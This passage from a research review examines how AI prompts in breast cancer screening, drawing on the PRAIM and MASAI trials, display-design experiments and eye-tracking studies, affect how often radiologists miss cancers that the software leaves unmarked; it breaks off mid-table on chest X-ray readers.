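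The viewer tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's list of cases. It also had a "safety net" for highly suspicious ones. If a radiologist judged such a mammogram unsuspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspected cancer, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. The alert was therefore a second-reader prompt, but the "normal" tag was visible from the start.

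| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | Without AI (201,079) | With AI (260,739) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 38.4 | 44.5 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 38.3 | 37.4 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with a similar recall rate. The adjustment doubled the gain in detection and turned an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Eisemann and colleagues needed it because radiologists had used the AI viewer more often for mammograms that the software classified as normal. They adjusted for the software's prediction and for which radiologists read the case, and a placebo analysis that should have found no effect found almost none. The adjustment was careful, but it does not replace random assignment.

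PRAIM is especially useful for studying unmarked cancers because the software also assessed the control group's mammograms and kept the results hidden. We can therefore compare how many cancers radiologists found among mammograms the software considered normal, with and without the tag. They found 20 in 154,891 such mammograms in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20.

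This looks like the loss that Alberdi and colleagues predict, with about 16 cancers missed. The gap is borderline statistically significant, and the figures are unadjusted. If radiologists tended to switch to their ordinary viewer when a mammogram worried them, that alone would have led to more cancers being found in the control group. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 39% of AI-group mammograms that received neither a tag nor an alert, some of which may have contained cancers.

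Even if the loss is real, the gain is much bigger. Radiologists accepted safety-net alerts that led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist would have caught some of these anyway, so 204 is an upper limit on what the alerts added directly, but most of them would have to be duplicates for the 16 to outweigh the rest. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, and every cancer in them had been missed, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with the 17.6% increase the programme achieved.

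### MASAI: AI that also decides who reads

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random, but it changed more than the prompts. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, which were 92% of the total, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

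Radiologists in the AI group always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after reading the images without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any difference between the groups could come from the marks, the scores, this instruction or the change in the number of readers, and the trial cannot separate their effects.

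The table's figures for the first 80,020 women come from Lång and colleagues. The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), except the final detection rates, which come from *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| MASAI | Double reading without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| **First 80,020 women** | | |
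| Cancers found | 203 | 244 |
| Women recalled | 817 | 861 |
| Recalled without cancer | 614 | 617 |
| Readings by radiologists | 83,231 | 46,345 |
| **All 105,915 women** | | |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The CAD-era explanation, that readers lowered their threshold across the board, does not fit this result because a lower threshold would have produced more false alarms.

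Lång and colleagues had expected the scores to influence the radiologists and wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A reader who sees a low score knows that cancer is very unlikely and should need stronger evidence to recall the woman than a reader who sees a high score. The 490 women in the top risk category accounted for 136 of the 244 cancers. On this view, following the machine's output is partly a sensible use of information about prevalence, and a programme can plan for it.

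The same bias could hide cancers in the low-scoring group. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, whose mammograms carried no marks. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the lack of marks lowered readers' median sensitivity on missed cancers from 71% to 39%. If it had the same effect in the trial, the radiologists would have found about 11 cancers in this group without AI, five more than they did. The gain of 41 cancers in the same part of the trial already accounts for any such loss. This rough calculation leaves out unmarked cancers on mammograms that had marks elsewhere, but it shows how a large drop in sensitivity can lead readers to miss few additional cancers when the software seldom misses one that a person could have found.

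Nobody can check the figure of 11 directly, because the team did not run the software on the control group's mammograms. A shortfall among low-scoring women would not prove that missing marks were the cause, because their mammograms also had one reader instead of two.

### Interval cancers as a measure of what readers miss

Interval cancers include those that readers missed at screening, so they are the closest clinical data come to a count of the cancers that prompts cause readers to miss. MASAI's researchers made them the trial's main outcome. PRAIM's published results cover detection and recall.

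MASAI had about 82 interval cancers in its AI group of 53,043 and about 93 in its control group of 52,872, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. This is good evidence against a large overall increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish a decrease or rule out an increase of 18%.

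A loss confined to unmarked cancers could easily fall within that range. The five cancers in the rough calculation above would become six or seven in the full trial, changing the interval-cancer rate by about 7% at most. A drop in interval cancers among the cancers the software marked would also offset this loss in the total.

Many interval cancers are not the result of a reader's mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases (68.9%) they could see no sign of cancer even in retrospect, which left 37 potential misses. At that rate, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group would have been visible at screening. A change in how carefully people read could affect only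 visible cancers like these. Some missed cancers also grow so slowly that they are not found until the next screening, so they never count as interval cancers.

Software leaves many interval cancers unmarked too. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that Norwegian screening had found but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers and 44.5% of the interval cancers. Better software may therefore mark more of the cancers that radiologists already find without marking many more of the ones they miss.

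Detection rates and interval-cancer rates can also give different estimates of benefit. In MASAI, screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next round. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have harmed the woman, so finding them exposed her to unnecessary treatment. The extra detections also raise sensitivity, which the researchers calculate as the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Even if both groups had had the same interval-cancer rate, sensitivity would have been about 78% in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the control group.

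In situ cancers are the main reason for this worry. They made up 22 of the 41 additional cancers in MASAI's first 80,020 women. In PRAIM, they accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women after adjustment, and the increase in invasive cancers was not significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic about MASAI's full results. It notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89. These results are encouraging, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

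The trial covered one round of screening in one country, as AJMC points out, and Lång and colleagues warn that readers could come to rely too much on AI over time. A longer trial would need to be very large to detect the effect. In a German trial of 3D mammography with nearly 100,000 women, even a 24% lower rate of cancers between screenings was not statistically significant, according to CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026).

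CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial, called EDITH, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Recruitment is under way, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). EDITH will have more than six times as many women as MASAI, so a similar comparison of interval cancers would have a confidence interval about 2.5 times narrower. To measure how many more unmarked cancers readers miss when they use AI, researchers would still have to run the software on the earlier mammograms of women with interval cancers in both groups and count the unmarked ones separately. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms for reanalysis with newer software, which could make the same count possible for that trial.

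## The view that the loss depends on how prompts are shown and explained

A third group of researchers, many of them psychologists who study visual search, think that design choices determine how many more unmarked faults people miss when they have prompts. One such choice is to have radiologists look at the images before they can see the software's marks, as in PRAIM and MASAI. These researchers accept that prompts can make people miss unmarked faults. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), by Kunar and Watson, describes an earlier experiment by Melina Kunar at the University of Warwick in which people without medical training missed more unmarked cancers with CAD than without it. But Kunar and others attribute much of this effect to features of the display, such as a red box that catches the eye before the person has looked at anything else,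 and they expect a better display to reduce it.

The weaker version of this view is that readers miss fewer unmarked faults with some designs than with others. The stronger version is that with the right design they find unmarked faults as often as they would unaided, so that *u* equals h_u. An experiment that compares two ways of showing prompts can support only the weaker version. Testing the stronger one requires a group or session without prompts, which many of these experiments lack.

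### Prompts after the first look

American regulators chose second-reader prompts for older CAD. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, reports that the FDA requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the CAD marks.

In 2022 Kunar tested whether this order helps when cancers are rare. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, partly because they stop searching sooner and partly because they need more evidence before they report anything. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

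Twenty people with no medical training, recruited through the university, each judged 1,000 mammograms with concurrent prompts and 1,000 with second-reader prompts. One mammogram in ten contained a cancer, which Kunar had copied onto a normal image. A red box marked 60% of the cancers, 20% had a box in the wrong place, and 20% had no box. A quarter of the normal mammograms also had a box. With second-reader prompts, participants first decided whether there was a cancer, then saw the mammogram again with its box, if it had one, and decided again.

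Participants missed 21% of cancers with second-reader prompts and 29% with concurrent ones, with no significant difference in false alarms. Second-reader prompts clearly helped when the box was in the wrong place, but the difference was not significant when there was no box. On correctly marked cancers, participants did worse with second-reader prompts, missing 11% instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that some had already answered "no cancer" and were reluctant to change their minds.

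These percentages imply a large gain on cancers without a correct box. Detection rose from about 60% to 74% if Kunar gave the three kinds of cancer equal weight in her overall figures, or from about 37% to 64% if she counted every cancer equally. Whether that gain outweighs the loss on marked cancers depends on how many cancers the tool marks. At the 60% sensitivity in this experiment, people find more cancers with second-reader prompts than with concurrent prompts. If the tool marked 90% of cancers and the detection rates stayed the same, people would find two or three more cancers in every hundred with concurrent prompts.

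Participants only pressed a key for "present" or "absent", so some may have given the right answer because of a box in the wrong place. Kunar thinks that people who had found nothing may have trusted that the software had detected something they had missed. They took an average of 1.3 seconds to make the first decision and 0.5 seconds to make the second, which left little time for a new search. Her signal-detection analysis found a lower decision threshold with second-reader prompts, but no overall difference in how well people told cancers from normal tissue. A lower threshold should also have produced more false alarms, and Kunar calls the combination puzzling.

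Second-reader prompts raise a different worry, that people may search less carefully at first because they know help is coming. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asked 52 non-experts to look for clusters of microcalcifications in synthetic images. Each person searched 100 images both without prompts and with prompts that appeared after a first search. Eye trackers recorded where 48 of them looked. Their gaze covered significantly less of the image during the first search, when prompts were still to come, than during searches without prompts.

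Even so, participants did not find significantly fewer of the unmarked targets with prompts than without them (p = 0.382), and they found more of the marked ones. This is the best evidence that a design can remove the loss, because Du-Crow and colleagues compared the same targets with and without prompts. But a small loss could have failed to reach significance. The study's eye-tracking result also strengthens the case against using the first look as the unaided baseline.

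Kunar takes her results as evidence against this worry, because people found more cancers when they searched before seeing the prompts. But she compared second-reader prompts with concurrent ones, so she could not tell whether her participants searched less carefully than they would have with no prompts.

Professional readers using second-reader prompts can also miss cancers they would have found unaided, as they did in the British trial that Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed. Pesapane and colleagues advise radiologists to read unaided first, although the radiologists in their study followed altered advice almost as often when they had done so. A proposal to show AI code reviews only after a person has read the change rests on the same reasoning.

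### Marks on request

Software can also show its prompts only on request. In another of Kunar's experiments, participants gave a first answer and then chose whether to see the prompts. They chose to see them for only 34% of mammograms, so they went without the help of many correct prompts. This arrangement led to more missed cancers than concurrent prompts did (32% against 26%) but fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Participants did not do significantly better on cancers without a correct box.

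In a more selective design, the reader clicks on a suspicious spot, and the software shows a mark only if it has one there. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a test in which four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 cases, including 40 cancers that the original screening had missed, with and without this help. At false-alarm rates below 10%, average sensitivity rose from 25.1% without the help to 34.8% with it.

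The radiologists gained 4.4 points, compared with 14 for the others, and one of the four radiologists did worse. They also took about three seconds longer per case. The researchers calculated that a weighted average of each radiologist's suspicion scores and the software's would have given a sensitivity of 32.7%, compared with the 29.3% the radiologists achieved by consulting the marks themselves.

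This design is meant to help with cancers that readers see but misjudge, and it spares them the distraction of false prompts elsewhere. It cannot correct an oversight, because readers don't click on spots they haven't noticed. On average, readers neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 places where the software had correctly found a cancer.

Hupse and colleagues compared marks on request with ordinary prompts in 2013. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases twice, once with each design. Their average score, based on how many cancers they located at low false-alarm rates, rose significantly from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with marks on request, while ordinary prompts made no difference. But the unaided score came from the sessions with ordinary prompts, before the readers switched them on. If the readers searched less thoroughly because they knew prompts were coming,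 as the participants in the 2019 eye-tracking experiment did, the unaided score was too low and the improvement is overstated.

*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) found no such improvement among non-experts. Participants found 67.3% of targets unaided and 65.7% when they could request marks, not a significant difference. The typical participant clicked on only 15 of the 36 targets that had a mark to reveal.

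When a click revealed no mark, participants reported a target only about 1% of the time. They were usually right not to report one, because most of those spots were harmless. But if the software had missed a real fault, the same habit would lead them to drop a correct suspicion and make an omission error. Only four of the 40 targets had no mark, too few to measure such a loss well. The overall figures from all three teams combine marked and unmarked faults, so a gain on the marked ones could hide a loss on the others.

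### Graded marks and written verdicts

With conventional prompts, a faintly suspicious spot gets the same mark as an obvious cancer, and a spot just below the tool's threshold gets none. Readers learn to discount such marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Graded marks use size or colour to show how strong the evidence is. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes a system whose marks varied in size with the estimated likelihood of malignancy.

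In 2016, Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe compared all-or-nothing marks with graded ones. Participants looked at six patches of coloured dots and picked the one most likely to be the target, which tended to be redder. Simulated software provided separate evidence about each patch. In the all-or-nothing version, it put a ring around 90% of targets and 10% of other patches. In the graded version, every patch had a ring, and a stronger colour meant stronger evidence.

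Participants discriminated better with graded marks than with all-or-nothing marks, and took no longer. The researchers had predicted this from a simulation that added the visible evidence to the software's evidence for each patch. All-or-nothing marks did worse in the simulation because they don't show how far a patch is above or below the threshold.

The advantage was weaker in a second experiment with 12 people, though it was similar whether targets were common or appeared in only 10% of displays. In a third experiment, the software graded only the patches above the threshold and left the rest unmarked. Participants did almost as well as when it graded every patch, and the difference was not significant. Graded marks therefore seem to help people mainly with judging the places the software marks, and there is little sign that they help people find faults in the places it leaves unmarked.

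Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks on the image with a short message beside it. This should have helped if a bright box on the breast drew people away from unmarked cancers. Their four experiments had 152 participants in total. One mammogram in ten contained a cancer, and the software detected two thirds of these cancers. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software detected a possible cancer. In the other two, every mammogram had a message, so the cancers the software missed were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

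Overall, people still missed more of the cancers that the software had missed. When every mammogram had a verdict, this gap was larger, and people missed more cancers in total and raised no fewer false alarms. An explicit all-clear seems to reassure people more than no message does, which is relevant to the "normal" tags in PRAIM.

The best of the four versions showed "Cancer Present" on suspicious mammograms and nothing on the rest. When Patterson and Kunar changed the wording to "Cancer Likely", people missed cancers with a message more often than cancers without one, and the researchers could not explain why. None of the four groups read mammograms without the software, so the experiments cannot show whether people using even the best version did as well as they would have unaided.

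A score for the whole image may also affect how carefully people look. In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues showed 43 people marks when they asked for them, and in one condition added a score from 1 to 10 for the likelihood that the image contained a target. Compared with the same images without a score, participants spent at least 5% less time on images scored below 4 and at least 10% more on those scored above 5. Too few of the low-scoring images contained targets to show whether the shorter search made people miss more of them.

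### Warnings about the software

Kunar and Watson changed what they told people about the software but kept the display the same. They ran three experiments, each with 40 people without medical training, and used concurrent prompts in all of them. In each experiment, half of the participants read about the benefits of CAD and half about its drawbacks.

In the first experiment, the warning said that using the prompts incorrectly was likely to make people miss a cancer. The warning made no significant difference to missed cancers or false alarms. This result supports Alberdi and colleagues' doubts about warning labels.

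The second warning was much stronger. It said that people sometimes fail to search properly because they rely on the prompts and that the prompts are often wrong, and it instructed the group, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The other group read that the prompts had accurately predicted where cancers were, and was told to use them. Half of the mammograms contained a cancer.

The warned group missed fewer of the cancers that had a box in the wrong place (p = 0.04) and raised fewer false alarms when a normal mammogram had a box. They found correctly marked cancers as often as the other group, so the warning did not reduce the benefit of correct prompts. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they missed cancers with no box (p = 0.45). The warned participants took 1.6 seconds per mammogram on average and the others took 1.7, so the warning did not make people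 search longer.

In the third experiment, Kunar and Watson repeated the strong warning with cancers in 10% of mammograms instead of half. The warned group again relied less on false prompts and raised fewer false alarms, but this time they did not miss significantly fewer cancers of any kind. The researchers point out that 10% is still well above the prevalence in screening.

Every participant read either a warning or an encouragement, so some of the difference may come from the encouragement making people rely on the prompts more than usual. The strong warning would also be hard to use in practice, because a clinic would have little reason to buy software it told its radiologists to ignore.

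### What each design changed and what it cost

Only one of these designs nearly removed the loss in a direct comparison with unaided reading, and the participants in that experiment were not radiologists.

| Design | Compared with | Unmarked faults | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts after a first decision | Concurrent prompts | Fewer missed if a box was elsewhere; no significant change if there was no box | More correctly marked cancers missed; a second decision on every image |
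| Prompts after a first search | No prompts | No significant loss | Less thorough first search |
| Marks on request (2020 experiment) | No prompts | Too few to measure well | 1.3 seconds more per image, not significant; no significant change in false alarms |
| Graded marks | All-or-nothing marks | No separate measure | No significant extra time |
| Message on suspicious images only | Message on every image | Fewer missed | No significant change in false alarms |
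| Strong warning | Encouragement to use prompts | Fewer missed at 50% prevalence if a box was elsewhere; no significant change at 10% | None found; fewer false alarms |

Much of this evidence comes from people who worked far faster than radiologists do. Kunar's participants made their first decision in little more than a second, while readers in the 2010 test of marks shown on request took about 85 seconds per case. A box that draws attention during a brief glance may matter less to someone who spends a minute or more comparing several views. Kunar's participants were also looking for copies of the same four cancers.

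Patterson and Kunar argue that laboratory results apply to experts because experts and novices share the same basic processes of visual search. They also note that experienced radiologists tend to interact with CAD less than inexperienced ones do, so a design that helps novices could have a smaller effect on experienced radiologists.

Kunar's longest sessions lasted about two hours, which is too short to show how a design performs after months of use. The effect of a warning seems especially likely to fade. Participants read it just before they started and received no feedback on their answers, whereas readers in a screening programme would see many unmarked mammograms turn out to be normal, which would weaken the warning's effect. Software that hides its prompts until the reader has recorded a decision doesn't rely on readers remembering a warning, but over time they may treat that first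 decision as a formality.

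## Whether readers fail to look or see the fault and dismiss it

A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it, feeling unsure, and treating the missing mark as a reason not to recall the woman.

If readers fail to look, having them search the image before any marks appear should help. If they see the cancer and dismiss it, searching first will help less, because they can still drop a doubtful finding once they learn that the software did not mark it. They would need a rule against dropping such findings, or a better idea of how often the software misses cancers of that kind.

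Eye trackers, which record where and for how long the eyes pause, can help show whether a reader failed to look at a fault or saw it and dismissed it. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes a method that uses eye tracking to classify missed cancers. A miss is a search error if the reader's eyes never rested on the area around the cancer, a recognition error if they rested there for a second or less, and a decision error if they stayed longer. A search error is a failure to look, and a decision error is the best available sign that the reader saw the cancer and dismissed it.

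Readers make both kinds of error even without software. Drew and Williams (2017) report in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* that readers never fixate about a third of the nodules they miss in lung cancer screening, so they do look at the other two thirds. As the title indicates, showing people which areas they had already looked at did not help.

### Letters hidden in noise

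The clearest evidence that prompts stop people from looking comes from an experiment that used no medical images. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, asked 47 untrained people to find a letter T among letter Ls on a noisy background. Ridley (2012), in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, describes the procedure. Half the displays contained one T. Participants clicked on it or on an "absent" button and then rated their confidence, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Half the participants worked unaided. The others searched the same displays with simulated CAD, which marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls. The researchers warned this second group that the CAD would sometimes miss a T or mark an L.

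The team ran two experiments, with about a dozen people in each condition. In the first, heavy noise made the letters hard to see, but anyone who noticed a T could easily recognise it. Unaided participants found 81% of the Ts. Participants with CAD found 97% of the marked Ts but only 56% of the unmarked ones. They were also more likely to never look directly at an unmarked T. They took about as long as the unaided group, but spent more of that time on marked places and less elsewhere.

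The marked and unmarked Ts were equally hard to find, so 81% is the baseline for both. CAD therefore brought a gain of 16 percentage points on marked targets and a loss of 25 on unmarked ones. If the software marks a share *s* of the targets, people find more of them with CAD only if

**16s > 25(1 − s), or s > 25/41 ≈ 0.61**

The simulated software marked 75% of the Ts, so participants with CAD found about 87% of all Ts, six points more than the unaided group. They would have found 93% if they had detected unmarked Ts as often as unaided participants did. After the researchers accounted for false alarms, however, the two groups were equally good at telling displays with a T from displays without one. Drew told Ridley that the benefit and the harm had roughly balanced.

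In the second experiment, the researchers reduced the noise and made the Ts and Ls look more alike, so the letters were easy to see but hard to identify. CAD brought no benefit, and participants did not miss significantly more of the unmarked Ts.

The experiments suggest that prompts make people miss more unmarked targets when the difficulty lies in noticing the target. But participants with CAD looked at less of the display in both experiments, and the increase in missed targets was significant only in the first. People can notice an easily seen target without looking straight at it, so looking at less of the display doesn't prove that they are missing more. Du-Crow and colleagues' participants also looked at less of the image when they expected prompts, but they didn't miss significantly more unmarked targets.

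The second experiment was a weak test of dismissal. The marks did not help participants decide whether a letter was a T, so participants probably gave them little weight and had little reason to draw conclusions from a missing mark. Radiologists may rely on the software more when a finding is ambiguous.

### Did the readers of 2004 become stricter?

Alberdi and colleagues considered both explanations for their 2004 results. They thought some readers had paid less attention to mammograms without marks and not finished searching them. They also had reason to believe that some readers had noticed an abnormality and then reinterpreted it because the software had not marked it. Those readers would have been using a detection tool to help with diagnosis, which its makers did not intend. They cite research in which readers sometimes used similar tools this way.

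The British trial offers some support for the idea that readers see the fault and dismiss it. Its readers could answer "recall", "no recall" or one of two intermediate options for cases they wanted to discuss. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman when working without CAD tended to move closer to a firm "no recall" when they used it. Readers who are unsure have usually seen something that bothers them, so the software seems to have affected how they judged it. Some of this shift would occur on any second reading, because readers pass most healthy women. But Alberdi and colleagues found no similar shift for women with cancer.

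If readers dismiss more of what they see, they should recall fewer women both with and without cancer. Signal detection theory can be used to measure this. Gommers explains it with two overlapping bell curves that show how suspicious mammograms look to a reader, one for women with cancer and one for healthy women. The reader recalls every woman whose mammogram falls above a threshold.

The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reader who cannot tell the two groups apart has a d′ of 0. The measure c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a higher c means a stricter reader. If H is the share of women with cancer whom readers recall and F is the share of healthy women whom they recall, then

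**d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For mammograms without marks, readers with CAD recalled 21% of the women with cancer and 6% of the healthy ones. Since z(0.21) is −0.806 and z(0.06) is −1.555, d′ is about 0.75 and c about 1.18. The group without CAD recalled 46% and 12%, which gives a d′ of about 1.07 and a c of about 0.64.

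| 2004 follow-up | d′ without CAD | d′ with CAD | c without CAD | c with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| No marks, without the four invisible cancers | 1.28 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Marks only in the wrong places | 1.54 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Readers applied a stricter threshold with CAD in every row. If the unaided readers had kept their d′ of 1.07 but been strict enough to recall only 6% of healthy women, they would have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers. By this estimate, the stricter threshold accounts for about 14 of the 25 percentage points between the groups, and poorer discrimination accounts for the other 11. Without the invisible cancers, the threshold accounts for about 15 of the 21 points.

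For mammograms with marks only in the wrong places, it accounts for about 11 of the 13 points. Discrimination barely changed, though it should have fallen noticeably if stray marks had drawn readers' eyes away from these cancers.

These estimates are rough. They treat each group as a single reader, although readers' thresholds differed, and they assume that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width. The first row comes from only nine cancers and 18 healthy women. The CAD group may also have been stricter from the start.

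Recall decisions alone cannot show whether readers saw the cancers and dismissed them, because careless searching can produce the same figures as a stricter threshold. Suppose that readers with CAD cleared half of the unmarked mammograms with hardly a look and read the other half exactly as the unaided group did. They would recall 23% of the women with cancer and 6% of those without, half the unaided group's rates. The actual figures were 21% and 6%. Readers who skip part of the search miss cancers, but also harmless spots that might have worried them, so they look stricter even if their standards have not changed.

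### Where radiologists look when they use AI

More recent studies have recorded radiologists' eye movements as they used AI. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had 12 Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. They read first unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara, the software used in MASAI. Transpara showed each case's overall risk category when they opened it, and they could click a button to show marks on suspicious areas, each with a score.

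| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

Only the changes in ROC area, coverage and time spent on the cancer were statistically significant. As in the letter experiments, people took about as long with the software as without it but looked at a smaller part of the image. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers as writing that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively".

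This narrower search did little obvious harm. The radiologist whose coverage fell most, from 16.3% to 11.1%, found 67 of the 75 cancers with AI and 57 without it. Even unaided, radiologists fixated only about a ninth of the breast and still found four cancers in five, so they must notice a lot without looking directly at it. The AI did not place 16 of the cancers in its highest risk category. In Gommers and colleagues' data, radiologists recalled these in 101 of 192 readings without AI and 108 of 192 with it. But the AI had marked some of the 16, so this is only indirect evidence about unmarked cancers.

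Missed readings of cancers fell from 165 to 115. The mix of search, recognition and decision errors did not change significantly, though it trended towards fewer recognition errors and more decision errors. A mark is most useful for a cancer that someone has glanced at without recognising. If marks prevent those errors, decision errors will make up more of the rest, even if the AI did not make radiologists dismiss more cancers.

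Some radiologists may have seen one of the cancers and dismissed it. Eight of the 12 recalled the woman, who had an ill-defined mass, when they read her mammogram unaided. Only four did with AI, which rated the mammogram as intermediate risk. Five who had recalled her unaided passed her with AI, and one changed the other way. The five may have judged the mass less suspicious because of the rating, but radiologists also change their minds between readings without any software.

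In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that a low AI score probably reassured readers and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. High scores seemed to prompt a second, more careful look.

#### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib and colleagues tested unmarked cancers more directly. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and their fixations per second fell from 0.47 to 0.44 (p = 0.03). Their fixations did not change when the AI was right. According to Hall, the researchers concluded that readers missed cancers because they put less effort into searching.

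In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism" and that "the visual search itself contracted". The difference in fixations is too small to support that conclusion. Over half a minute, readers made about 13 fixations instead of 14, while the number of missed cancers roughly doubled. One fixation fewer could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but a rate for the whole image does not show where readers looked. Pesapane also says that readers dwelled for less time on these cancers, but in Taib and colleagues' abstract, the shorter fixations (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56) occurred on healthy mammograms with false prompts.

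Those healthy mammograms provide some evidence of dismissal. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one on which the AI had placed three prompts, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI. Prompts draw attention to a place, so the other eight probably didn't overlook the prompted areas. More likely, they took the low scores as a sign that nothing was wrong. The same reasoning could lead a reader to dismiss a cancer with a low score or no mark at all.

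In a separate experiment, Gommers varied when the marks appeared. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms without AI, with marks on request, and with marks visible from the start, in random order. She deliberately included 48 cases that the AI had got wrong, either cancers with scores too low for a mark or healthy mammograms with scores high enough for one.

Radiologists recalled 27% of the low-scoring cancers unaided, 20% with AI marks on request and 12% with AI marks from the start. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The radiologists' suspicion scores changed more clearly. Over the 48 cases, the area under the ROC curve was 0.38 unaided, 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with marks from the start. An area below 0.5 means that the radiologists generally rated the healthy mammograms as more suspicious than the cancers. They did so even unaided,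 and the AI marks made them do so more often.

Hiding the marks until the radiologist clicked made no significant difference. It should have helped if the main problem were that marks draw the eye away from the rest of the image. But radiologists saw the AI's overall category immediately either way, and a "low" category could make them search less as easily as it could make them dismiss what they found.

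#### Three readers of chest X-rays

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that correct prompts can widen the search. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes that simulated an AI's output and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the share of the lungs they looked at was 10.5 percentage points higher than without boxes, and they took 4.9 seconds longer. The researchers describe this as finding the nodule fast and then verifying it thoroughly.

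The results on X-rays without any boxes are more relevant to dismissal, although there were only 12 with a nodule and 48 without.

| X-rays with no box | Nodules found, unaided | Nodules found, boxes in use | False alarms, unaided | False alarms, boxes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 48 | 13 of 48 |
| Radiologist 2 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 17 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
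| Radiologist 3 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 48 | 6 of 48 |

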